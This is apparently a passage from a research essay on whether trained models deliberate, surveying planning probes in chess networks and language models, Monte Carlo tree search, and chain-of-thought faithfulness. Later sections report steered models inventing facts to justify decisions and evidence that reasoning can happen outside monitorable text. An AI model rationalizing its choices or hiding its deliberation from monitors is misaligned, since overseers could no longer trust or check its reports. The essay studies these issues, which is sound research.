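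The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different tests. Maar and colleagues test whether the middle of a line hints at the rhyme when the model has no other information about it. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the middle of the line helps the model reach a new rhyme while the first line is still present and the steering is still on. The first test could detect a slight hint that makes no visible difference in the second.

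### Where the plan is, if there is one

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined 14 models from three families, with up to 70B parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other models, the effect was near zero.

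Those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there often changed the rhyme, but it may have altered either the model's choice of a future word or only its record of the word it has to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues' main intervention has the same ambiguity. There is clearer evidence that Gemma-3-27B moves the information elsewhere in preparation for the next line. Five attention heads account for most of this transfer. Patching them together reproduced about 90% of the effect, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

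In general text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from token frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) similarly finds that information about future tokens falls off sharply with distance in a random generation task.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, apply a stricter test. They count a feature as planning only if it corresponds to a later word and suppressing the feature removes that word, changes the next word and changes at least one word in between. When Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", no feature met all these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word, so the researchers classify the rhyme as improvised.

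The model was also tested on 60 simple programming problems that it could solve. Planning was found in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 could not be classified as either. In one planned solution, a formula for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, a feature in the model represented a "2" before the model reached it in the formula. Suppressing that feature led the model to write a different, incorrect solution.

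An earlier version of the same model, without instruction training, prepared for both this "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the right one. The model had represented both alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show that it had predicted the result of either.

### Representing an option and scoring it

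A network can represent one of its later outputs without representing any alternatives. Even if it represents several alternatives, it may not predict how well each would turn out, and the five-and-ten failure requires a comparison of those predictions.

| Study | One later output | Several alternatives | Alternatives scored by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
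| Cruz | Yes, weakly at the seventh move | Yes, in selected positions | Not shown |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Yes, even when the network plays something else | Different layers favour different moves | Only in separate passes, and the choice often disagrees |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Yes | Yes, two rhymes | Not shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Yes, mostly over short distances | Not tested | Not tested |
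| Maar and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ma and Rui | Yes, but used at the line break in only one model | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Yes, in some tasks | Yes, in at least one task | Not shown |

Leela's network meets condition 1, since it represents several possible moves. It partly meets condition 2, because it seems to compute some consequences of a sequence of moves, such as what a rook could do from its new square. But nobody has found evidence that the network predicts a result for each candidate move within a single pass.

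Condition 3 is harder to judge. The network would later have to make the third move in a puzzle itself, so its representation of that move could count as a prediction of its own behaviour. But it could equally be a representation of the best move, whoever plays it. The experiment can't separate the two, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which Leela would go on to play the best moves. They could be separated by testing a line in which the network reliably makes a mistake two turns later. If its present choice took that mistake into account, the network would be using a prediction of its own behaviour, though still about a later move rather than the current one.

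The network only partly meets condition 4. Information about rival lines affects its choice of move, but the forgotten puzzles show that it does not reliably choose the move that leads to the position its value head rates highest.

The language models meet conditions 1 and 3 in some cases, and their predictions are again about later outputs. There is no evidence that they meet condition 2, unless a word's fit counts as an outcome. They also fail condition 4, because it requires predicted outcomes.

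The "accountant" example does contain a self-fulfilling step. "Bookkeeper" would also fit someone who handles financial records, but if an early leaning towards "accountant" makes the model write "an", "bookkeeper" is no longer grammatical. The model could rule out a better answer this way without having judged it to be worse.

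## Search programs built around a trained model

A chess network can often recognize that a sacrifice wins, but only when it is run separately on the position after the sacrifice. A search program uses ordinary code to try out moves in a model of the game, run the network on the resulting positions, and pick a move based on the results. In Millidge's terms, the program is a direct optimizer with an amortized optimizer inside it.

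### Monte Carlo tree search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Like Leela's, its network outputs a probability for each move and a *value*, an estimate of how the game will end. AlphaZero has the rules built in, so it can compute exactly which position follows each move.

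AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, has to learn what its actions lead to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to take an internal summary of the situation and a hypothetical action and predict the next summary and the immediate reward. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and learned to play 57 Atari video games.

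Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. The tree begins with the current position, called the root, and usually grows by one position per simulation. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score. It repeats this at each position it reaches until it arrives at one that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree, and the network outputs a value and a set of move probabilities for it.
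3. It passes the value back along the line and updates the average value and visit count of every move on the way.

The selection score of a move *a* is

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move *a*, and it starts at 0. *P*(*a*), the *prior*, is the probability that the network assigns to *a*. *N* is the number of simulations that have chosen a move from this position, and *n*(*a*) is the number that chose *a*. The number *c* sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried.

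After its simulations finish, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits at the root. In training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. The search tends to visit moves with high values more often, so the visit counts are an indirect comparison of predicted outcomes.

The priors make the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, but lost none of their 100 games. Search designs from 2026 keep the same basic structure. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a design that combines the network's preferences with the values observed so far at each step down the tree.

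Search affects the final choice more in some tasks than in others. In Go, MuZero continued to benefit from searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. In Atari, it played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone, and it gained little from more than about 100 simulations. By the end of training, much of the benefit of searching had moved into the network.

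### Where the program predicts itself

AlphaZero's training adjusts the network's move probabilities, or priors, to match the search's visit counts. The priors therefore predict the program's own choice. Deeper in the tree, they steer each line towards the moves the program would probably play later. They do the same for the opponent's moves, because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the agent can model the opponent using its own policy with the roles reversed. The value at the end of a line also depends on self-prediction, because the network learned to estimate it from the results of the program's own games.

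Errors in these predictions can lead the search to choose worse actions. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that control simulated bodies by searching over short sequences of actions. Such agents usually learn their value estimates on the assumption that a policy network will choose the later actions, even though the search will choose them. Adding search made an agent called MR.Q perform worse, but the same kind of search helped TD-MPC2, a similar agent whose model was about as accurate.

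Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimation. The search selects actions that were rare in the value function's training, favouring those with estimates that are too high. To counter this, they use the lowest estimate from several value functions. With this change, the searching agent outperformed leading methods, both with and without search, across more than 50 tasks. Unlike the error in the five-and-ten problem, this error concerned what the agent would do later and made some options look too good.

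At the root, however, a prior predicts the choice the program is making now. AlphaZero therefore has the kind of self-prediction condition 3 requires, but it doesn't use that prediction to calculate what a move leads to. The root prior only affects how many simulations each move receives, though this can still cause the program to miss a better move.

### A winning move that the search never tries

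Suppose values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and *c* is 1.5. Move A has a prior of 0.99, and every simulation of it returns 0.5. Move B has a prior of 0.01 and a true value of 1, but its *Q* starts at 0. As long as every simulation has gone to A, the scores are

$$\text{A: }\;0.5+1.485\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}\qquad\qquad \text{B: }\;0+0.015\sqrt{N}$$

After 800 simulations, A scores about 0.55 and B about 0.42. B overtakes A only after about 1,300 simulations, when both scores are about 0.54. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, so without some other source of exploration it would never have tried B.

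The first simulation of B raises its *Q* from 0 to 1. From then on, the search sends every simulation to B, but A still has about 1,300 visits. A program that plays the most visited move therefore needs about 2,600 simulations in total before it plays B.

The delay depends heavily on B's prior and its starting value:

| B's prior | B's starting value | Simulations before the search first tries B |
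|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | About 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | About 100 |
| 0.01 | 0 | About 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 0 | About 113,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

MuZero's *c* starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of simulations, so MuZero would take about 1,600 simulations to try B in the original example.

Training on the search's visit counts can reinforce this neglect. If the search never visits B, the network learns to give B an even lower prior, which makes the next search less likely to try it. AlphaZero counters this during training by adding random noise to the priors at the root. If the noise raised B's prior from 0.01 to 0.05, the search would try B well within its 800 simulations.

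*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that a search that leaves some actions untried can be worse than no search. In its example, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples its action from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. An agent that has only two simulations and uses them on the two most probable actions never tries the third, so it earns 0.

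They fix this by randomly sampling which actions to simulate, without repeats and according to the network's probabilities. If the values are accurate, the action this selects is on average at least as good as following the network. When they train the network on the search results, they fill in the missing values of untried actions with an estimate of what the policy earns on average, so that an action isn't penalized just because the search skipped it.

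However, *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that when the program has to act, a neutral value can leave a lot of probability on untried actions, which may be catastrophic where a single bad move ends the game. The search in that paper never plays an action it hasn't visited, which can be a sensible precaution.

### Neglect compared with a spurious counterfactual

The neglected move resembles the rejected 10-dollar bill. The program predicts that it won't play B, so it leaves B out of its search and plays A. The prediction is about the current choice and helps make itself true, although no theorem about provability is involved.

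But the program's 0 for B is a placeholder that every untried move receives, and isn't derived from the prediction that the program will play A. In this example, one simulation of B replaces the placeholder with the correct value, however low B's prior was. More search therefore corrects the mistake, whereas it makes the proof-searching agent more likely to find a spurious proof.

The difference is smaller in the code than this description suggests. The selection formula treats a placeholder of 0 the same as a measured value of 0. Starting B at 0.5 would end the neglect more than ten times sooner. A probabilistic agent has a similar problem if a programmer replaces an undefined 0/0 with a low default. In both cases, an option can lose because of a default value that wasn't calculated from its consequences.

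Fixing this with more search also depends on an accurate simulation of B. MuZero's network has to learn what follows each action, and its training data contain few examples of actions that the agent avoids. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predicted rewards with the real ones for every short sequence of actions in three simple environments. The prediction errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

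He et al. then gave every action the same prior, so that the search no longer favoured the agent's usual actions. The search failed completely in two of the environments, and in the third it did much worse than the same search with an exact model. They conclude that the original priors also keep the search away from actions about which the model is unreliable.

The actions MuZero usually takes can therefore affect which errors its model makes. If the model's estimate of an unfamiliar action is too high, the search may lead the agent to try it, and the result can correct the model. If the estimate is too low, the agent may keep avoiding the action, as the stuck Q-learner avoids the 10. The error could then persist, but the agent would not have arrived at it by reasoning about its present choice.

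### Setting an action by fiat

A search program inserts each candidate action into its model without modeling why the agent would take it, so the choice normally doesn't count as evidence about the agent. Causal theorists write *do*(*a*) for an action set this way, independently of whatever would normally have led to it. Inserting an action into a *learned* model doesn't guarantee this independence.

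*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem using an agent that can stay at home, for a reward of 0.6, or visit a forest. In the forest, the agent meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best plan for the forest is to hug only teddies, which earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

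Suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward from its two actions alone, without the type of bear. In the past, the agent made the right choice in the forest 90% of the time. Among the occasions on which it hugged a bear, the share of teddies was therefore

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

The model learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns 0.9×1 − 0.1×0.5, or 0.85. The planner compares this with 0.6 and goes to the forest. But if it commits to hugging whatever it meets, the average reward is 0.5×1 − 0.5×0.5, or 0.25. The 0.85 estimate relies on a hug being evidence that the agent has seen a teddy, which doesn't hold when the planner chooses the hug regardless of what the agent sees.

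When Rezende and colleagues tested agents on this task, a search that looked three steps ahead with such a model consistently favoured the forest. In another experiment, an agent that learned its policy inside the model expected a reward of more than 0.6 and earned less. The error grows as the agent's past behaviour improves, because an agent that hugs only teddies gives the model no data on hugging grizzlies.

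Among search programs, this is the closest tested case to a spurious counterfactual. The model treats an action as evidence about the agent's circumstances, so the planner picks the worse option. Here the error makes the option that the agent takes look better than it is, but a similar error could equally make an option look worse. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical model that learns that leaving hospital makes patients more likely to be healthy, because the patients who stayed in the past were sicker. A planner that relied on this model might avoid keeping patients in hospital.

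In the bear example, the information comes from past behaviour and concerns a later action. The first action doesn't cause this error, because the model has all the information the agent had when it chose between the forest and home. MuZero-style search is less affected, partly because it also uses the learned value of the position after the first action, and that value is correct. Rezende and colleagues remove the error by having the model also predict which action the agent would have intended before any random exploration. That intention carries the information about the bear, so the model no longer has to infer it from the hug.

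Even the first action could reveal which version of the agent was acting if the training data came from several versions. Suppose only early, weak versions often took a certain action, and they played badly afterwards. A model that didn't know which version was acting could learn that the action leads to low rewards, when the real cause was the weak play that followed. This is an inference from how such systems learn; Rezende and colleagues did not measure the effect.

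### Language models that simulate before they act

The simplest search with a language model keeps the best-scored of many sampled answers. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten independent answers is right is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

A perfect scorer would then find a right answer 89% of the time. An imperfect scorer may overrate a wrong answer and pick it, and drawing more samples gives it more chances to do so. The method can also miss options, much as tree search does. An answer with a 1% chance per sample fails to appear in 100 samples about 37% of the time.

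Only some quality scores predict outcomes. A scorer that checks a proof examines an answer that already exists, so it needs no counterfactual. If the scorer instead estimates how a customer will react to a message, it predicts the outcome of an option, and the system meets conditions 1, 2 and 4.

Other systems simulate actions before taking any. Reasoning via Planning (2023) uses one language model both to propose steps and to predict the state each step leads to, and Monte Carlo tree search chooses among the steps. WebDreamer (2024), which works on websites, uses a language model to describe the probable result of each candidate click and scores those descriptions before clicking.

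These planners deliberate in the full sense. A simulation that runs for several steps also has to predict the agent's later actions. As with the Q-learner, the code that makes the comparison is outside the network but part of the agent.

The planners should still handle the ordinary five-and-ten problem. The system gives the simulator two prompts that describe the same situation, except that the agent takes the 5 in one and the 10 in the other. The simulator predicts 5 dollars for the first and 10 for the second. The planner chooses only after it has both predictions, so its final choice can't be an input to either. This implements the separation of agent from environment that Demski recommended for the proof-searching agent.

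### Where the protection weakens

The protection depends on the simulator treating the action only as a fact about the world. The following cases show how that could fail, but they are inferred from how these systems work, not from observed failures.

A language model learns from text in which people usually have reasons for what they do. If a prompt describes an experienced trader suddenly selling everything, the model may predict a crash, because in most such stories the trader knows something. The model has then treated the sale as evidence about the trader, even though the prompt set the action. An instruction to ignore the trader's reasons may help, but it doesn't give the model knowledge of the effects of *do*(*a*).

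The risk grows if the same language model both chooses the actions and simulates their results. The tendencies that lead it to choose the $5 are then also present when it predicts the result of taking the $10. Sharing weights isn't enough to cause a failure, since the simulator can still predict that the agent ends up with $10. But information about the choice is no longer kept separate from the simulator.

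Now suppose the prompt includes a statement that the model is simulating itself and a record in which it has always taken the 5. The model could infer that it would take the 10 only if someone had tampered with its instructions, and so predict that taking the 10 will end badly. The planner would compare this prediction with 5 dollars and take the 5, which adds another case to the record. Engineers could build this planner today, and it would meet all four conditions. As in the cosmic-ray example, its false prediction about the 10 would help cause it to take the 5.

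Copies and predictors of the agent weaken the protection even if the simulator makes no such inference. Suppose Garrabrant's twins, who get nothing if their choices differ, are planners of this kind. To predict the result of taking the 10, each planner's simulator has to predict what the other planner will do. If it expects planners of this type to take the 5, it predicts that taking the 10 will earn nothing, so both planners take the 5.

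In this example, the simulator has used a prediction of the present choice, because the other planner makes the same choice for the same reasons. Whether its result for the 10 is wrong depends on the theory of choice. If only one planner switched to the 10, it would get nothing. If switching means that the shared program chooses differently, both planners would get 10. Simulation by fiat doesn't specify which of these two changes to simulate. The same ambiguity arises with a predictor that has read the agent's code, and with other environments that react to an agent's policy.

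AlphaZero also trains against a copy of itself, but its opponent moves second. In a simulation, the opponent's reply depends on the position after the program's move, not on which move the program was likely to choose. The two planners have no such position to respond to, because each has to choose before it sees what the other has done.

To test for the failure that involves a record of past choices, researchers could keep the options and payoffs fixed and change only the information in the simulator's prompt about who is acting and what that agent has chosen before. The planner would have produced a spurious counterfactual if a record of taking the 5 lowered the predicted payoff of the 10, and correcting that prediction changed the planner's choice.

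## Reasoning models that write out their deliberation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. In that text it can list its options, simulate each one and pick the best, while a search program needs outside code to do this. If it has to choose between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill, it may write that the first would leave it with 5 dollars and the second with 10, and then take the second. This looks like deliberation by a trained policy, but we still need to know whether the text produces the choice.

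### A fixed mapping in a loop

Each run of the network produces one token, which becomes part of the input to the next run:

$$y_{t+1}\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the *y*s are the tokens the model has written so far, and π with parameters θ is the trained network. The parameters don't change while the model writes, so every step applies the same fixed mapping and the sceptic's first premise still holds. But the input changes at every step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad. The network's depth limits how far it can compute in one step, so the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back.

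A network with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 50,000 layer computations, each depending on the one before, although results from the last layer can return to the first only as written tokens. Millidge described this way around fixed depth. Each run of the network is amortized, but the model can generate options and compare them over the course of the text.

Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the final answer, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. This is the policy-gradient method again, except that each token of the reasoning counts as an action. A common version samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

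Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the five-and-ten choice. If seven take the 5 and one takes the 10, the average is 5.625, and training makes the text that led to the 10 more likely. If all eight take the 5, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. When a model takes the 10 in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will include at least one that does. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, identify this as the reason such training failed to improve their model, which got no signal from prompts where all the attempts confidently made the same mistake.

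The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a model that writes an absurd claim about the 5 and then takes the 10 gets the same reward as one that takes the 10 after sensible reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, point out that training rewards a correct final answer without checking that the answer depends on the reasoning.

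### A comparison or a report

If the written comparison of the two bills causes the model's choice, the model meets condition 4. But the network may have selected the 10 as soon as it processed the prompt, and the text may only justify that choice. The predicted outcomes would then appear in the text without affecting what the model does.

Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc reasoning*, and they propose a measure of how much an answer depends on the reasoning before it. Let *p* be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and *p*₀ the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells it not to reason. The necessity of the reasoning is

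$$\frac{\log p-\log p_0}{-(\log p+\log p_0)}$$

This measure is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer would be very unlikely without it. For *p* = 0.9 and *p*₀ = 0.1, it is about 0.91. A second measure replaces the reasoning with text of the same length from an unrelated task, to test whether the answer depends on the content of the reasoning or only on the extra runs of the network.

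On some tasks, a model clearly needs written reasoning to reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues picked three kinds of puzzle, including calendar arithmetic, on which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, is right less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. The model usually can't have had those answers before it wrote out its reasoning. The five-and-ten choice is much easier, and a capable model could take the 10 without any written reasoning. We should therefore expect post-hoc reasoning to be especially common in choices like this one.

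### Evidence that the choice comes first

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a software tool or reply without one, using questions from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. They trained probes to predict each decision from the model's activations just before it began to reason.

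They measured the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes reached above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, accuracy dipped, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The early reading matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

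To steer the models, the researchers took the average difference between the early activations in tool and no-tool cases and added or subtracted it. They tested 100 examples in each direction. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions flipped:

| Model and benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
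| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a pattern from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no decisions.

The reasoning often adapted to the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

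*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar tests on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models follow instructions and can write out their reasoning, but they were not trained specifically as reasoning models. They answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. Probes predicted the coming answer almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.988, on whether a sentence contained an anachronism and whether an action was socially acceptable. The probes did worst on logic puzzles, with scores from 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning also helped the models most on these puzzles, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

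Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions. Some steered models made up a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others wrote the right premises but gave answers that didn't follow from them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

These flips don't prove that a commitment made before the reasoning controls the answer. Both teams kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering may have partly pushed the model towards particular answer words.

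Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were much less accurate than on the other models, except on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than the random control. Steering had little effect even on anachronisms, where the probes could read the answer early. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models rely more on what they have written. The steering method could also explain the weak effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which uses different parts of the network for different inputs, needs another technique.

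### Evidence that the choice comes late

Mendi and Bent studied a decision that is harder to infer from the prompt. Qwen3-8B follows a conversation between several people and must decide whether to speak now or stay silent. Speaking is the correct choice at about 13% of the decision points, for example when the group has accepted a false claim.

Before the reasoning began, a probe predicting the decision from the model's activations scored 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a probe given only the text of the conversation. The activations therefore added little information about the decision beyond what was in the text. The activation probe's score stayed close to this baseline for most of the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.976 near the end.

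Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision without reasoning. In that version, a probe at the same point in the prompt scored 0.997, which shows that the method can find an early decision when there is one.

The late score may simply reflect text in which the model has already written down what it is going to do. Mendi and Bent therefore tested whether changing the reasoning changes the decision. With reasoning switched off, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. But some of this difference comes from the format. When they replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length, the model spoke more often than it did with its real reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved its decisions back towards those it made with full reasoning. Mendi and Bent describe the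 effect of the content as modest but statistically reliable.

The difference between the tool study and the conversation study probably comes more from the tasks than from the models, since both used Qwen3 models. The BFCL questions mix simple requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that no available tool fits. A probe could predict the model's decision by detecting how well the tools fit the request, even if the model had not yet decided. A text-only baseline like Mendi and Bent's helps show whether a probe is detecting this fit or a decision.

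### Why an early leaning does not make the reasoning idle

Reasoning can affect a model's choice even when the model has a real leaning beforehand. When the early and late readings agree 80% of the time, the reasoning may have changed the model's choice in some of the other 20% of cases. Where they agree, the reasoning may have worked as a check. An accountant who guesses a total and then adds up the column usually confirms the guess, but would have abandoned it if the sum had been different.

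Cox and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence in two ways. Replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Inserting reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of the models' answers about anachronisms. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the models didn't need the reasoning to reach them but contrary reasoning could still overturn them.

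A probe can also detect an option that the model does not choose. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one answer, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. Probes applied before any reasoning predicted whether a model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as another language model that read the full reasoning. Other probes could identify the hinted option early on, did little better than chance midway through the reasoning, and recovered by the end. In two of the three models, their final accuracy was above 86%, and they remained accurate when the model had rejected the hint.

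An early leaning also matters for the five-and-ten problem because it gives the model information about its present choice while it is still evaluating its options. The evidence from Sokoban, chess and rhyming verse mostly concerned later moves or words. For the leaning to produce a spurious counterfactual, it has to distort the model's reasoning, and that reasoning has to affect the choice. If the leaning already fixes the choice, a false claim about the 10 only rationalizes that choice. If the model has no leaning, the false claim needs another source of self-prediction, such as the prompt or something the model has already written.

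One of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples comes close to this. A user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool is available. Without steering, the model calls the tool with the name of the city. When the researchers steer it away from tool calls, its reasoning raises an unfounded concern that the tool might also require a state, and it then doesn't make the call.

But the pattern the researchers added may not represent the model's own choice. Cox and colleagues think their probes pick up general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than thoughts like "my answer is A". If so, steering may directly change how the model judges the question, without any self-prediction. The steering also continued throughout the salon example, so it could have produced both the worry and the refusal. A better test would steer the model only before it starts to reason, then check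 whether removing the worry from the text restores the tool call.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A written comparison reveals only the part of the model's work that passes through the text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's training methods affect the work done outside the text. They found that models can do more without written reasoning when the base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning it predicts text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

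One such change in architecture undoes part of Millidge's argument about fixed depth. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, so that some of its reasoning steps never appear as text. A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, as the Sokoban network does before each move, so intermediate results can return to an earlier layer without first being written as text.

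Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. They treat both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model will be to monitor. Both abilities also weaken the sceptic's inference that a model made no comparison because its text contains none. A future model might compare both bills internally and write only "I'll take the 10", or write out a sensible comparison while an unwritten one determines what it does.

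### A five-and-ten failure in prose

In this invented example, a model can take one of two bills from a table and keep it. Nothing in the prompt suggests that either bill is fake. The left column contains the model's reasoning.

| What the model writes | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| "I can take the 5 or the 10." | Represent both options (condition 1) |
| "I can already tell that I'm going to take the 5." | Predict the choice it is making now |
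| "I would only pick the ten if something were wrong with it, so that I could hand it in as a forgery." | Find a state of the world that would explain the unlikely action |
| "So if I pick the ten, it will turn out to be worthless." | Use that explanation to predict the outcome (conditions 2 and 3) |
| "The 5 is worth 5 dollars. I'll take the 5." | Compare the predicted outcomes and act on the result (condition 4) |

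The mistake is in the fourth line, and it is easy to miss because an observer could reason in almost the same way. Suppose that one 10-dollar bill in 1,000 is a forgery, and that the agent always picks up forgeries but picks up a genuine ten only once in 10,000 opportunities. Someone who sees the agent pick up a ten should then conclude that the probability of a forgery is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.0001}\approx0.91$$

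On that estimate, a ten that the agent picks up is worth only about 91 cents on average. But this calculation assumes that the agent picked up the bill because it had noticed something wrong. In the example, the model hasn't inspected anything. Picking up the ten can't make it a forgery, so the chance that it is fake is still one in 1,000, and taking it is worth $9.99 on average. The planner that learned to expect teddy bears whenever it hugged made a similar mistake about a later action.

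The model might write the second sentence because training made it lean towards the 5, or because the prompt contains a record of earlier choices. It could also write it by chance, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Even if the sentence appears in only one run out of 1,000, it is part of the input for every later token in that run. It then becomes evidence about what the model will do, and the choice in the last line makes the sentence true.

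The experiments above support some of these steps separately. Models can have a detectable leaning before they reason, steered models invent premises that suit a conclusion, and the content of written reasoning can affect a decision. None of the experiments showed all the steps together in an unsteered model.

Training should also make the failure rare, because a model that receives real rewards for such choices will learn to favour texts that end with the 10, as long as some of its attempts do.

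To test whether a particular failure of this kind was real, researchers could stop the model after the second sentence, replace that sentence with a neutral one of the same length, and let the model continue. If the model then predicted a higher value for the 10 and took it, the self-prediction would have caused the bad choice. If the model still took the 5, either the written self-prediction had no effect or an unwritten one led to the same choice.

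### Copies and Newcomb-like questions

Existing tests of language models' decision theory pose problems related to the five-and-ten problem, but not the problem itself. Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, some with agreed answers and some on which decision theorists disagree. They found that more capable models tend to express more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's action as evidence about the world. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This is relevant because the fourth line of the invented example also treats an action as evidence. But a model that endorses evidential reasoning when asked about Newcomb's problem might not use a prediction of its own choice when it has to act.

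Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play games. In a prisoner's dilemma, they told each model how similar the other player was to itself, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and was zero at 100% similarity.

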